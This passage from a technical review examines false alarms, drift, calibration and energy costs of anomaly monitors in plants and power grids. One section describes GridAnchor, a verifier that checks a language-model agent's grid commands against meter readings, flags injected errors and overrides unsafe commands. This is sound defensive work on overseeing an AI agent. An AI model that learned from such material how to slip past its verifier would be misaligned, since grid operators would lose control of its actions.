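Maintenance raises false alarms when the monitor isn't adjusted for it, and missed detections when someone mutes the monitor and forgets to switch it back on. During a 2020 exercise on SWaT, operators let the level in one tank range from 250 to 1,000 mm. In the 2015 training data, it had stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm. Raman and colleagues report that AICrit, a monitor trained on the older data, raised false alarms. They note that operators change such ranges by hand for ordinary reasons, including maintenance and shifts in demand.

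*CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) describes the longest public field dataset, which covers 89 years of operation from 36 wind turbines at three wind farms. It contains 44 series that lead up to a fault and 51 normal ones, each with a year of training data so that a model can learn seasonal effects. Every ten-minute record has a status, and the scoring ignores records in which the turbine was under maintenance, down or running at restricted power.

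Leaving these periods out is reasonable because the operator already knows about them, but the scores then don't cover these regimes, and they depend on the status being right. Gück and colleagues warn that at two of the farms the system often logs the status only when it changes, so a brief communication error can leave the wrong status in place.

### Ageing equipment, lost data and drifting clocks

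An ageing sensor tends to cause missed detections first, while each day's change is too small to notice, and false alarms later, when its readings no longer fit those of other sensors. For the dissolved-oxygen sensors discussed in *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025), the causes of drift include fouling and membrane wear, and drift can develop faster than scheduled maintenance corrects it.

Control loops help hide such errors. If a level sensor starts to read 20 mm low, the controller fills the tank until the reading is back at the set point. The reading then looks normal, but the tank is 20 mm too full. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) notes that the same happens in heating and ventilation. Recalibrating the sensor then makes the readings jump, which can set off false alarms if the monitor has adapted to the drift.

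Slow drift is hard to learn to detect without examples. *GridAnchor* (2026) presents a learned verifier for feeders, the lines that carry power to local customers. Leaving one type of error out of the training data usually reduced the area under the precision–recall curve only slightly, by a median of 0.016. Leaving out drift reduced it from 0.902 to 0.237, because the residuals for drifting data were no larger than those for clean data.

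False alarms can also increase as actuators age. When SWaT was new, the inlet valve of its first tank took 7 to 9 seconds to open or close. Five years later it took 12 to 15 seconds, and AICrit, which had learned the old relation between the valve and the flow, raised alarms that Raman and colleagues count as false. A maintenance engineer might well want to know that the valve has slowed that much, so whether such an alarm is false depends on what the monitor is for.

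Even a small sensor error may cause many false positives. In *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift*, Li, Malialis and colleagues (2025) simulated arsenite contamination in two water networks whose chlorine sensors read 2% low. In four scenarios, their method produced 122 to 266 false positives and 7 to 34 misses. They think the sensor offset probably caused the false positives.

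The effect of lost data depends on how the gap is filled. Repeating the last value makes a healthy sensor look frozen, and writing a zero makes it look broken, so both tend to cause false alarms. Filling the gap with the model's own forecast makes the residual zero and hides whatever happened in the meantime. Raman and colleagues reduced false alarms from lost packets by discarding invalid packets before they reached the monitor and by requiring a deviation to last for a set time. A monitor that hardly uses the missing sensors may be unaffected. With an extra 20% of meter readings missing, the verifier in *GridAnchor* had a false positive rate of 4.91%, against a target of 5%.

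Clock drift affects error rates mostly when the plant's operating conditions are changing. If two meters measure the same load while it rises by 2 megawatts a minute, and one clock is 30 seconds slow, readings with the same timestamp differ by 1 megawatt even though nothing is wrong with the line. At steady load the difference disappears. Jamshidi and colleagues point out that misaligned clocks make a single event appear at different times on different devices, which can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. These timing errors raise the false alarm rate, and loosening the alarm threshold to tolerate them raises the missed detection rate.

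### Remedies and what they risk

The most direct remedy is to use a separate model and threshold for each regime. This requires enough data from every regime and a reliable way to tell which one the plant is in. If a fault makes the plant look like it is in a different regime, the monitor may choose the wrong model and find nothing unusual. *Continual learning-based probabilistic slow feature analysis for multimode dynamic process monitoring* reports results for a method that used local models for the coal plant's three modes. Its false positive rates were 0.3% or less in the first two modes, but 48% and 64% on its two scores in the third.

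A single model can instead learn the modes one after another, though *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on a new mode ruins performance on old ones. A variant of the coal plant monitor penalises changes to parameters that mattered in earlier modes. After learning all three modes in turn, it had T² false positive rates of 1%, 8% and 4% and still detected practically every faulty sample.

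A monitor can also check its inputs and abstain when they lie outside the conditions in its training data. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends a version of this, in which the monitor suspends decisions after a change of regime, retrains on the new normal data, and then resumes. The plant is unmonitored in the meantime. Serious faults also push readings outside the familiar range, so a poorly designed input check can make the monitor abstain on a fault it would otherwise have detected. An evaluation should count an event as missed if the monitor abstained throughout it, and should report the hours of abstention.

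Adaptive thresholds change with operating conditions. At two of the three wind farms, Gück and colleagues trained a small second network to predict how large the autoencoder's error should be for the current inputs. The monitor raises an alarm when the actual error exceeds the prediction by a fixed margin. *Modeling and Physics-Enhanced Fault Detection in Wastewater Pump Stations* (2025) argues that thresholds should be adaptive because the best value depends on the pump, the pipework and the sensor noise. However, a fault also changes the inputs, so it may raise the threshold along with the error.

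Retraining has the most serious side effect, because the monitor can learn to treat a slow fault as normal. Suppose a fault adds 0.1 standard deviations to the residual each day. With a fixed reference, the average residual crosses a threshold of 3.09 standard deviations after 31 days. If engineers instead reset the reference every week to the previous week's average, the average residual stays within about one standard deviation of it. The monitor then flags at most about 2% of samples, however large the fault becomes.

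*Staying Alive* (2025) reports measurements from a refinery fractionator, a column that separates oil products. After the process itself changed, with a higher pressure drop, retraining cut the model's squared prediction error from 58 to 0.3. After a flow sensor began to drift, retraining also cut the error, by about 15%. Operators want the model to adapt to the process change, but in the drift case it is partly learning the sensor's faulty readings.

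Adaptation can also fail while false alarms stay low. One monitor on the coal plant updated itself whenever a new normal sample arrived. In the third mode its false positive rate was at most 1%, but none of its three scores flagged more than 7% of the faulty samples. *Continual learning-based probabilistic slow feature analysis* attributes this to difficulty in following abrupt changes, so the monitor may not have missed the fault by adapting to it.

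Some monitors are designed to adapt to faults. Li, Malialis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks*, treat a background leak as drift so that the monitor can keep checking for blocked pipes. When it detects the drift, it raises a flag and retrains, in some cases on the next 500 samples, or about ten days of data. The retrained monitor treats the leaking network as normal and doesn't keep flagging the leak, so this approach works if someone recognizes the original flag as a leak.

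One method for contamination distinguishes it from sensor drift by the size of the departure from the reference. It treats a moderate departure as drift and retrains the monitor, and it treats a large one as contamination. The best limits for each scenario were found by experiment, which an operator couldn't do in advance. Contamination that built up slowly could stay between the limits, trigger retraining and become part of the reference.

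An operator, rather than the monitor, can decide whether a change in the data is a fault or a normal change in operating conditions. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated steel-rolling mill, where a new product and a failing bearing can cause similar changes in the data. The system detects the change, adapts its model, and shows the operator how each sensor's influence on the model's output has changed. An expert had identified one motor current as the key signal for bearing wear, and its influence shifted when the bearing began to fail. However, the system adapts while the operator is still deciding. It would be safer to delay the update until the operator approves it, or to keep the original model running alongside the new one so that gradual changes remain visible.

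How long to wait before retraining is a separate problem. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) observes that standard drift detectors signal a change but don't indicate how much new data reliable retraining needs. After retraining, the model's old error rates no longer apply, so someone has to test it again.

### Calibration guarantees after a shift

The guarantee behind conformal calibration holds only while new normal data resemble the calibration data. After a shift, a target rate of $\alpha$ gives way to a weaker limit,

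$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha + D$$

where $D$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. For a bell curve that moves by one standard deviation, $D$ is 38%. The guarantee for a target of 0.1% therefore weakens to about 38%, although the actual rate in the example is 1.8%. More calibration data from the old conditions doesn't help, because it doesn't reduce $D$. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026) lists sensor drift and process changes among the reasons why its calibration data may stop being representative.

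Recalibrating a monitor on normal data from its new operating conditions can bring the false positive rate back to its target. *GridAnchor* moved a verifier to a different feeder with a target rate of 5%. The actual rate was 5.97% with the old feeder's calibration data and 5.01% after recalibration on clean records from the new feeder. Even after recalibration, the verifier's ranking was worse than that of a model trained on the new feeder, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.719 compared with 0.788.

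Calibrating each operating regime separately gives a guarantee for each, but rare regimes supply little data. A target error rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration samples. At one sample every 30 seconds, a two-hour start-up supplies 240, so the plant has to start up five times before a threshold can be set for that regime.

### Reporting by regime

Pooled error rates can hide failures on the events that matter most. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) tested a leak detector on two years of data from BattLeDIM, a leak-detection competition. In the second year, the detector found 11 of 16 leaks, a miss rate of 31%. It found all seven abrupt leaks, each within half a day, but only four of the nine that grew slowly, and those took 6 to 21 days to detect.

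A composite score hides even more, because it combines false positives with other measures. The CARE score, which Gück and colleagues propose for their turbine data, is normally a weighted average of four parts, with two fifths of the weight on the share of normal samples that the monitor does not flag. Their autoencoder scored 0.66, and random guessing scored 0.5. A monitor could score 0.66 by flagging no normal samples and averaging 0.43 on the other three parts, or by flagging 25% of normal samples and averaging 0.60 on the other three. Gück and colleagues plot the four parts separately, but they pool all seasons and all three farms. The anonymised timestamps preserve the time of year, so other researchers could calculate a false positive rate for each month.

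The table below gives an example of a more useful report, using invented numbers for a monitor that makes a decision every 30 seconds. It includes the hours of normal data used to calculate each false positive rate and the number of events used to calculate the figures for misses and delays.

| Regime | Hours of normal data | False positive rate | False alarms per day of operation | Events missed | Events caught within 10 minutes |
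|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 6,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 2 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| High load | 2,400 | 0.5% | 14 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Maintenance | 300 | 4% | 115 | not tested | not tested |
| Start-up and shutdown (worst tested) | 60 | 12% | 346 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| All regimes pooled | 8,760 | 0.4% | 12 | 7 of 34 | 23 of 34 |

In the pooled row, the monitor looks tolerable, with 12 false alarms a day and a miss rate of 21%. During start-up, it raises false alarms faster than the maximum manageable rate for a console and detects nothing in time. Start-up accounts for less than 1% of the hours, so it barely affects the pooled false positive rate. The untested cells for maintenance belong in the report too, because an operator who saw only the pooled row would assume that its miss rate also applied during maintenance.

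## What does monitoring cost in energy?

The term "energy overhead" covers both the electricity a monitor's computer draws and the energy the plant loses when an alarm changes how the process runs, for instance by turning down a wind farm that was working normally. The loss from alarms can be thousands of times larger than the electricity the computer uses.

### Power overhead and energy per decision

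Researchers usually give the computing cost as a power overhead, in per cent, or as an energy per decision, in joules:

$$\text{power overhead} = \frac{P_{\text{on}} - P_{\text{idle}}}{P_{\text{idle}}} \times 100\%, \qquad E = (P_{\text{on}} - P_{\text{idle}})\,T$$

Here $P_{\text{on}}$ is the computer's average power while the monitor runs, $P_{\text{idle}}$ is its power without the monitor, and $T$ is the time the monitor takes to process one window of data. A watt is one joule per second, so a computer that draws an extra 2 W for a tenth of a second uses an extra 0.2 J.

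Both figures depend on the idle baseline. If the computer already collects sensor data for another purpose, the baseline should include that work, and only the extra computing counts toward the monitor's energy use. If the computer is there only to run the monitor, all the power it draws counts, including between decisions.

The duty cycle is the share of time the monitor spends computing. A monitor that computes for 0.1 seconds in every 10 has a duty cycle of 1%. If it draws an extra 2 W only while computing, it adds 0.02 W on average.

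The meter has to be fast enough to catch such short bursts. In *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers*, Fanariotis, Orphanoudakis and Fotopoulos (2025) measured them by having the chip send a pulse on one of its pins for as long as the model ran. A precise multimeter added up the energy used during the pulse, and they subtracted what the idle chip would have used in the same time.

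### A test on a Raspberry Pi

Jamshidi and colleagues measured both quantities for STGAT, their detector of corrupted clocks, on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small general-purpose computer. Sensing devices sent the Pi voltage, current, temperature and power readings, which it processed in overlapping windows of 60 samples. For the baseline, the Pi kept receiving and storing data with the detector off. A USB meter recorded the Pi's power draw once a second.

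They ran ten half-hour trials under each of five conditions: normal clocks, growing drift, sudden offsets, timing jitter, and the 2038 overflow of 32-bit clocks. After a warm-up, the trials produced 15,000 windows. They averaged the results within each trial and based their statistics on the 50 trials, because neighbouring windows resemble each other.

| Quantity | Mean | Range across trials |
|---|---|---|
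| Processing time per window | 28.5 ms | 24.8–32.6 ms |
| Processor use while computing | 35.0% | 29.7–40.8% |
| Power overhead | 31.5% | 26.8–36.2% |
| Energy per window | 0.043 J | 0.035–0.052 J |

The processing time starts once a window is complete, so it excludes the wait for 60 samples. The figures also pool all five conditions, so they don't show whether overhead differs between, for example, normal clocks and jitter.

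These figures leave the detector's energy use unclear. Dividing 0.043 J by 28.5 ms gives about 1.5 W of extra power. If that is 31.5% of the baseline, the baseline is about 4.8 W. But a new window came only every six seconds, and the Pi may have drawn the extra 1.5 W only while computing or for the whole six seconds.

| | Extra power only while computing | Extra power all the time |
|---|---|---|
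| Average power overhead | 0.15% | 31.5% |
| Energy per window | 0.043 J | 9 J |
| Extra electricity per year | 0.06 kWh | 13 kWh |

This calculation isn't in the paper, and we can't tell which column is right from a meter that takes one reading a second. Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that their meter can't measure the energy of single decisions and describe 0.043 J as an average estimate.

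The higher figure may be more accurate. If the Pi's power averaged 31.5% above the baseline over a whole trial, the bursts of computing can't explain it, because the Pi would have had to draw more than 300 W during each one. Something else must then have used power between windows, such as software waiting for data or a processor that stayed at a higher clock speed. Multiplying by 28.5 ms leaves out most of that energy. Comparing the Pi's total consumption over half an hour with the detector on and off would be a simple way to check.

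For a plant on mains power, the answer hardly matters. A 1.5 kW pump uses 13 kWh in less than nine hours.

### Monitors on microcontrollers

Energy matters more in a sensor that runs on a microcontroller, a chip with a slow processor and often less than a megabyte of memory. MLPerf Tiny is the most popular benchmark for machine learning on such chips. Its anomaly detection task uses sound recordings of toy cars, some of them faulty, and a model qualifies if it reaches an ROC-AUC of 0.85. Bartoli, Veronesi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Energy and Latency in TinyML*, describe the procedure:

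1. Load a fixed input onto the chip and run the model repeatedly, for at least ten seconds and at least ten runs.
2. Do this five times and report the median number of runs per second.
3. Connect an energy monitor that also powers the chip, repeat the test, and report the median energy per run in microjoules (millionths of a joule).
4. Check the model's accuracy on a full set of validation data.

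They criticise it on four grounds. A single trigger signal starts the measurement, so the result includes the energy used by the steps before and after the model runs. The energy test uses far fewer inputs than the accuracy test and reports no uncertainty. Chips are hard to compare because no single number combines energy and speed. A typical energy monitor supplies 1.8 to 3.3 volts, while the cores of many modern chips need less than 1 volt.

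Their alternative measures the current through a small resistor next to the processor core, using two trigger signals to mark where each phase begins and ends. They ran the benchmark's reference autoencoder 1,000 times on a recent chip with a neural accelerator, a circuit built for neural networks. Each run used 216.1 µJ in total: 150.3 µJ to load the input into memory, 24.9 µJ to run the autoencoder, and 40.8 µJ to process and send the result. Reporting only the autoencoder's energy would leave out 88% of the total.

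*Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (Angioli, Persson and colleagues, 2026) tests a lower-energy detector on the same task. The detector feeds the sound into a reservoir, a recurrent network whose random weights never change, and scores the network's state by its distance from normal states, much as Shi and colleagues score residuals. To save energy, Angioli and colleagues replaced the reservoir's random connections with a ring, so that each step shifts numbers along instead of multiplying by a matrix, and computed the score only once, at the end of a recording. The table shows results for an older microcontroller without an accelerator.

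| Detector | Energy per window | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original reservoir | 82 µJ | 0.843 |
| Ring | 54 µJ | 0.843 |
| Single score | 53 µJ | 0.868 |
| Ring and single score | 24 µJ | 0.869 |
| Ring and single score, full-size input | 264 µJ | 0.897 |
| Reference autoencoder, full-size input | 1,828 µJ | 0.860 |

The versions that use 54 and 82 µJ fall just short of the benchmark's target. The single score saves energy and improves detection, possibly because it leaves out the first part of each recording, when the reservoir is still filling up.

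Angioli and colleagues estimated these energies by multiplying each run's measured time by the chip's datasheet power, about 75 mW, so the energy column is proportional to processing time. The estimates leave out the energy used to turn raw sound into the model's inputs, which might well be more than the smallest detector uses.

The reservoir versions with a single score need about 195 windows to reach a decision, so the smallest one uses roughly 5 mJ per decision. Windows also arrive every 32 ms, much more often than on the Raspberry Pi. STGAT therefore uses about 1,800 times as much energy per window as the smallest reservoir (0.043 J against 24 µJ), but only about ten times as much average power (7 mW against 0.75 mW), on the lower reading of the STGAT test.

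The choice of chip can affect energy use as much as the choice of detector. The reference autoencoder's estimated energy on the older chip is about 73 times what Bartoli and colleagues measured on their chip, although the two methods differ. But an accelerator doesn't always save energy. Fanariotis and colleagues found that their accelerator cut the energy use of a large image model by a factor of 143. It raised the energy use of a tiny digit-recognition model by about half, because that model kept the accelerator busy only 5% of the time. Many monitors are closer in size to the tiny model than to the large one.

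### Missing standards

Almeida, Beserra and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of energy use by machine learning on small devices and found 25 that met their criteria, published from 2020 to 2025 (*Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems*). Twelve measured energy with an instrument. Others calculated it from equations, inferred it from processing time or simulated it, and two did not explain where their figures came from. Some studies report joules per experiment and others report average power or energy per run, and there is no common protocol for converting between them. Only two of the 25 concern industry, so there is even less evidence on plant monitors.

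The choice of energy measure matters when comparing devices. Piechocki and colleagues ran a people-counting model every 30 seconds on several devices. Each run took 0.6 ms on a Raspberry Pi 4B with an accelerator and about 1.4 seconds on a small Arduino board. Yet the Pi used 93.5 J per 30-second cycle and the Arduino only 2.45 J, because the Pi draws far more power while idle. Energy per run with idle power subtracted is the right measure for comparing models on one chip, but it excludes the power that accounts for this difference.

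On the most efficient board tested, running the model every five minutes instead of every 30 seconds cut the number of decisions by 90% but reduced daily energy consumption by only 6%, from 2.64 to 2.48 kJ. At the five-minute interval, a developer who wants longer battery life has to reduce the power the board draws while asleep, since making the model smaller would barely help.

### Energy, memory or time: which runs out first?

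Energy is the tightest limit for battery-powered sensors. Almeida and colleagues describe a tracking tag that draws 15 microwatts and should run for more than three years on a 675 mWh battery. The same battery would run the smallest reservoir detector for about five weeks and the reference autoencoder for about 12 hours, counting only the energy each detector uses for computing. It would run the Raspberry Pi for eight minutes.

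In such devices, the radio often uses more energy than the model. A wearable in the same review used 0.31 Wh in an eight-hour shift to scan for Bluetooth signals and about 0.000008 Wh a day to run its algorithms. This favors running the monitor in the sensor and transmitting only alarms. False alarms still use energy in a wireless sensor, since it has to send each one.

Power can also be scarce at remote plants. Howes, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Sensing of Inaccessible Physical Fields*, argue that instruments for small off-grid reactors have to run on less than ten watts. Their model estimates temperatures and flows inside a reactor from sensors at its edges. It raises no alarms itself, but a monitor could compare its estimates with readings. On a small graphics computer, its fastest reported configuration processed 17 samples a second at 7.06 W, and the full ten-layer model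 processed 1.78 a second at 7.58 W. The full model therefore used about ten times as much energy per sample (4.3 J compared with 0.4 J), but the power supply has to deliver nearly the same power in both cases.

A controller in a sealed cabinet without a fan has a similar limit, because all the electricity it uses turns into heat. An extra 1.5 W on top of 4.8 W might matter there even though the electricity costs almost nothing, because a processor that overheats slows down and takes longer to make each decision.

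Memory often rules out a monitor before energy does. In Angioli and colleagues' comparison, the best conventional detector needed about 650 KB for its parameters, more than the 512 KB of storage on their microcontroller. A nearest-neighbour detector needed 7 GB because it has to store all its training data. Fanariotis and colleagues warn that a model that exceeds a chip's working memory can fail silently, so a failed monitor would look like one that had detected nothing.

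When data arrive quickly, processing time is the first limit a monitor reaches. The reference autoencoder took 24.5 ms to process each window on the older microcontroller, and a new window arrived every 32 ms, so the autoencoder alone occupied the chip 77% of the time. Slower processes leave plenty of time. The verifier in *GridAnchor* takes about 9 ms on one processor core to check a power grid whose settings change every 15 minutes.

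### The energy a plant loses

*GridAnchor* also measures the second kind of energy overhead, which is rarely measured, though it does so in simulation. It models a rural power network with about 100 buses (connection points) and so much wind and solar power that, without control, voltages would leave the permitted band in 31% of time steps. The controller can charge or discharge batteries, or curtail the renewable generators, which means running them below what they could produce.

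Three learned agents run this network in sequence. The first forecasts load and generation, the second estimates the voltages, and the third, a small language model, issues commands to the batteries and generators. Each agent uses the previous one's output without checking it, so an early mistake, such as a wrong unit, can lead to a harmful command. In the worst case, a unit error in the third agent's message pushed seven buses above the voltage limit.

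The verifier sits between the agents and the network and works through these steps every 15 minutes:

1. Compare the agents' numbers with the meter readings and with a simplified physical model of the network.
2. Give every number an anomaly score, and flag the suspicious ones using thresholds from conformal calibration on clean data.
3. If nothing is suspicious, carry out the command unchanged.
4. Otherwise, replace flagged forecasts with the last values that passed the check, run the voltage estimator again, replace any voltages that still look wrong, and ask the third agent for a new decision.
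5. If the new command is also suspicious, find the closest command that keeps all voltages inside the band, with a safety margin.

With a target of 5%, the false positive rate was 5.07% on steps with no injected errors. During an injected error, it rose to 16.74% on the numbers that were still correct. One wrong number also disturbs the physical comparison for its neighbours, so the monitor flags some correct values too. False alarms were about three times as likely when an operator would most want to know which number was wrong.

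The table compares ways of protecting the network over 16 simulated days, with about 126 injected errors per run. The area under the precision–recall curve, from a separate test, measures how well each detector ranked wrong messages above correct ones.

| Protection | Bus readings outside the voltage band | Energy curtailed | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700% | 30.1 MWh | – |
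| Verifier | 0 | 32.7 MWh | 0.846 |
| Classical bad-data test | 0.0002% | 32.2 MWh | 0.576 |
| Recomputing each message with several models | 0.0009% | 40.1 MWh | 0.830 |
| Safety filter on every command, no detector | 0 | 50.0 MWh | – |
| Expert controller that knows the true state | 0 | 30.0 MWh | – |

The verifier curtailed about 2.7 MWh (8.9%) more than the expert. That would cover the Raspberry Pi's extra electricity for about 200 years, even on the higher reading. Correct and mistaken interventions both contribute to the loss, and the totals don't separate them. Real agents would presumably make fewer errors than the experiment injected, so the loss over 16 ordinary days should be smaller.

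The safety filter adjusts every command that comes too close to the limits, whether or not anything looks wrong, and it curtailed 67% more than the expert. With a detector, the network can instead run closer to its limits most of the time and keep a wider margin only when something looks wrong.

A better detector did not reliably save more energy. The classical test was much worse than the verifier at ranking messages, but it curtailed slightly less and left almost no violations. The differences in violations between the verifier and the other detectors over 16 days are not statistically significant. All the detectors used the same procedure for correcting commands, which probably produced most of the benefit.

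### How a cautious fallback wastes energy

A plant's response to an alarm can affect energy overhead more than the alarm rate does. *GridAnchor* describes a simpler fallback, tried during development, that replaced suspicious voltages as well as forecasts with their last accepted values. Old voltages can be far from the current ones, so the correction needed a safety margin of 0.032 at each end of the permitted band, which runs from 0.95 to 1.05. The final design needed a margin of only 0.007. The larger margin left about a third of the band usable, compared with 87% in the final design. Over 12 simulated days, this fallback curtailed 1,434 MWh, while the expert curtailed 158 MWh.

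In one run, removing the margin altogether reduced curtailment from 33.6 to 31.3 MWh, but 0.0141% of bus readings left the voltage band. The operator has to decide whether preventing those violations is worth curtailing an extra 2.3 MWh.

A plant can estimate its own yearly loss from false alarms. Suppose each one switches the process to a fallback that lasts $h$ hours and wastes $\ell$ kilowatts, and that switching back takes a further $r$ kilowatt-hours. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ an hour, and any that occur during a fallback have no further effect, the expected loss in a year of 8,760 hours is

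$$E_{\text{year}} = \frac{8760\,\lambda}{1+\lambda h}\,(h\,\ell + r)$$

The fraction is the number of interventions per year. Its denominator prevents counting the same hours twice and is close to 1 when alarms are rare.

In an invented example, the monitor makes a decision every 30 seconds. Each false alarm makes a pumping station waste 20 kW for half an hour and then use another 2 kWh to return to normal, for a total of 12 kWh.

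| False positive rate | False alarms per hour | Interventions per year | Energy lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 6,570 | 79,000 kWh |
| 0.1% | 0.12 | 990 | 12,000 kWh |
| 0.01% | 0.012 | 104 | 1,300 kWh |

Running the monitor on a computer that drew 10 W more would use an extra 88 kWh a year, but preventing eight false interventions would more than offset this. STGAT's implied false positive rate is about 2.6%. With a decision every six seconds, that rate would keep this station in its fallback most of the time if each alarm switched it over automatically.

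The rate $\lambda$ in the formula should count alarms after any grouping and delay. A full shutdown of a healthy plant, which safety engineers call a spurious trip, can make $r$ much larger than $h\ell$, because the plant has to heat up or refill before it produces anything. If alarms only go to an operator's screen, the loss depends on how often the operator acts on a false one.

Missed detections also waste energy. An undetected leak makes pumps work harder for weeks, so raising the threshold to avoid false interventions can increase the total loss. A complete estimate also includes the energy that correct interventions use and the expected number of missed events multiplied by the energy each one wastes.

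### Comparing energy and errors

Some ways of saving energy don't affect accuracy. In one study that Almeida and colleagues review, switching on a microcontroller's built-in fast memory cut a network's energy per run by 80% without changing the model. Halving the input also halved the energy but lowered accuracy by 0.4%. That loss is minor for the network's task, which was judging the hardness of objects. But in a monitor that makes 2,880 decisions a day, getting another 0.4% of them wrong could mean up to 12 more false alarms a day.

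Using more energy doesn't guarantee fewer errors either. In Angioli and colleagues' test, a trained recurrent network needed about 1.9 billion operations per recording and reached an ROC-AUC of 0.753. The smallest reservoir needed 1.2 million and reached 0.869. (The recurrent network ran with default settings because tuning it would have taken too long, so it might have done better with more effort.)

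Bartoli and colleagues recommend comparing devices by their energy–delay product, the energy per run multiplied by its duration. This product can stay almost the same even when energy and time both change substantially. When they lowered their chip's voltage and clock speeds, the autoencoder's own energy fell by 18% and its processing time rose by 24%, so the product rose by only 2%. That change would benefit a battery-powered sensor, but the added delay might be too long for a fast protection system.

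The product also does not account for errors. In another invented example, two monitors detect the same share of faults, each decides every 30 seconds, and both can trigger the pumping station's fallback.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per decision | 0.01 J | 0.05 J |
| Processing time | 10 ms | 30 ms |
| Energy–delay product | 0.1 mJ·s | 1.5 mJ·s |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
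| Computing energy per year | 0.003 kWh | 0.015 kWh |
| Plant energy lost per year | 79,000 kWh | 12,000 kWh |

Monitor A scores 15 times better on the energy–delay product, but the plant uses 67,000 kWh more a year with it. If the same two monitors ran in battery-powered sensors and an engineer reviewed their alarms each morning, the plant would lose nothing, and A might be the better choice. A score that also included errors would have to weight them, and the right weight differs between these two cases.

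A more useful comparison sets the alarm budget and the time limit for detection first, then lists each monitor's detection rate, average extra power and energy lost per intervention. An operator can then discard any monitor that another matches or beats on every measure. In Angioli and colleagues' results, this rules out the autoencoder, because the reservoir with the same input used a seventh of the energy and had a higher ROC-AUC. It doesn't decide between the two best reservoirs, because one used less energy (24 µJ against 264 µJ) and the other had a higher ROC-AUC (0.897 against 0.869). MLPerf Tiny treats their detection performance as equivalent because both pass 0.85. At a plant, the choice would depend on the battery, the cost of an intervention and how many faults each reservoir catches within the alarm budget, which ROC-AUC doesn't measure.

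## Do results from a simulator carry over to a real plant?

Researchers have tested most learned monitors for chemical plants only on simulated data. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 12% of the methods had been run on real industrial data. Companies rarely release such data, because it contains details of their processes.

Two studies from 2026 ran the same detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on physical equipment, and both report lower scores on the equipment. But in each study the equipment ran a different process from the simulator, so neither can show how much of the drop comes from simulation.

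### Thirty detectors on a pilot plant

Hartung and colleagues used a small distillation plant in Straubing, Germany, with two columns, 34 sensors and actuators, and a capacity of five tonnes a year. They ran it with water, a mixture of butanol and water, and a group of chemicals called OMEs. The water runs provided about 520 hours of steady operation and the OME runs about 30. Some faults, such as clogging, overheating and operator mistakes, happened during routine operation. The researchers caused other kinds on purpose and left out start-up and shutdown. Muraleedharan, Ferre and colleagues published the recordings in *Experimental time series data with and without anomalies*.

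The benchmark compares 26 neural networks with four classical methods. Each method had up to 24 hours of computing time, including the search for good settings. The average F1 score across all 30 methods was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the pilot plant. The best score on any of the three pilot datasets was 0.718.

*NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) also includes the pilot recordings in a larger collection, which it presents as the first set of anomaly data from real chemical processes. The collection adds runs from a laboratory plant and labelled data from a working process at BASF, the German chemical company. The BASF data is closest to what an operator would have, but the company has withheld some details of the process, and the annotations are much less detailed than those from the universities. A researcher can score a monitor on this data but will often struggle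 to explain why it missed an event.

### How much of the drop comes from the base rate?

F1 rises with the base rate $\pi$ even for a monitor that always alarms, so a fair comparison of F1 scores has to account for $\pi$.

Hartung and colleagues give the base rates of the pilot data but not of the simulated data. They ran the benchmark with the TimeSeAD library, which loads a version of the Tennessee Eastman data published by Rieth and colleagues. In that version, a faulty test run lasts 48 hours and the fault starts 8 hours in, so about 83% of the samples are abnormal. The table compares the results with the scores two useless monitors would get. The areas under the precision–recall curve come from the supplement, *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, which lists every method's scores.

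| Test data | Base rate | Average F1 | Best F1 | F1 from always alarming | Average area | Area from random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 83% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.91 | 0.906 | 0.83 |
| Water | 25% | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.40 | 0.216 | 0.25 |
| Butanol | 41% | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.58 | 0.376 | 0.41 |
| OME | 36% | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.53 | 0.491 | 0.36 |

The F1 score of a monitor that always alarms would fall from 0.91 on the simulator to an average of 0.50 on the pilot plant. This drop of 0.41 is larger than the 0.33 that the real methods lost, so the difference in base rates could account for their entire drop.

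The scores are also poor in absolute terms. On butanol, 22 of the 30 methods scored below 0.58, so flagging every sample would probably have worked better. On the simulator, the average method also did worse than flagging every sample.

This comparison uses the ordinary per-sample F1, whereas Hartung and colleagues used a version based on how far alarms and events overlap. Wagner, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *TimeSeAD*, define it. It is a form of range-based scoring with a small penalty when the alarm comes in pieces. Its precision swaps the roles of alarms and events and gives longer alarms more weight. A monitor that never stops alarming produces one alarm as long as the recording, which covers every event completely, so its detection rate is 1. For a recording of $L$ samples with $n$ events, its precision is

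$$\pi\left(\frac{L-1}{L}\right)^{n-1}$$

Ten hours of data sampled every 30 seconds gives an $L$ of 1,200. With five events, the extra factor is 0.997, so the scores for constant alarms hardly change under the library's recommended settings.

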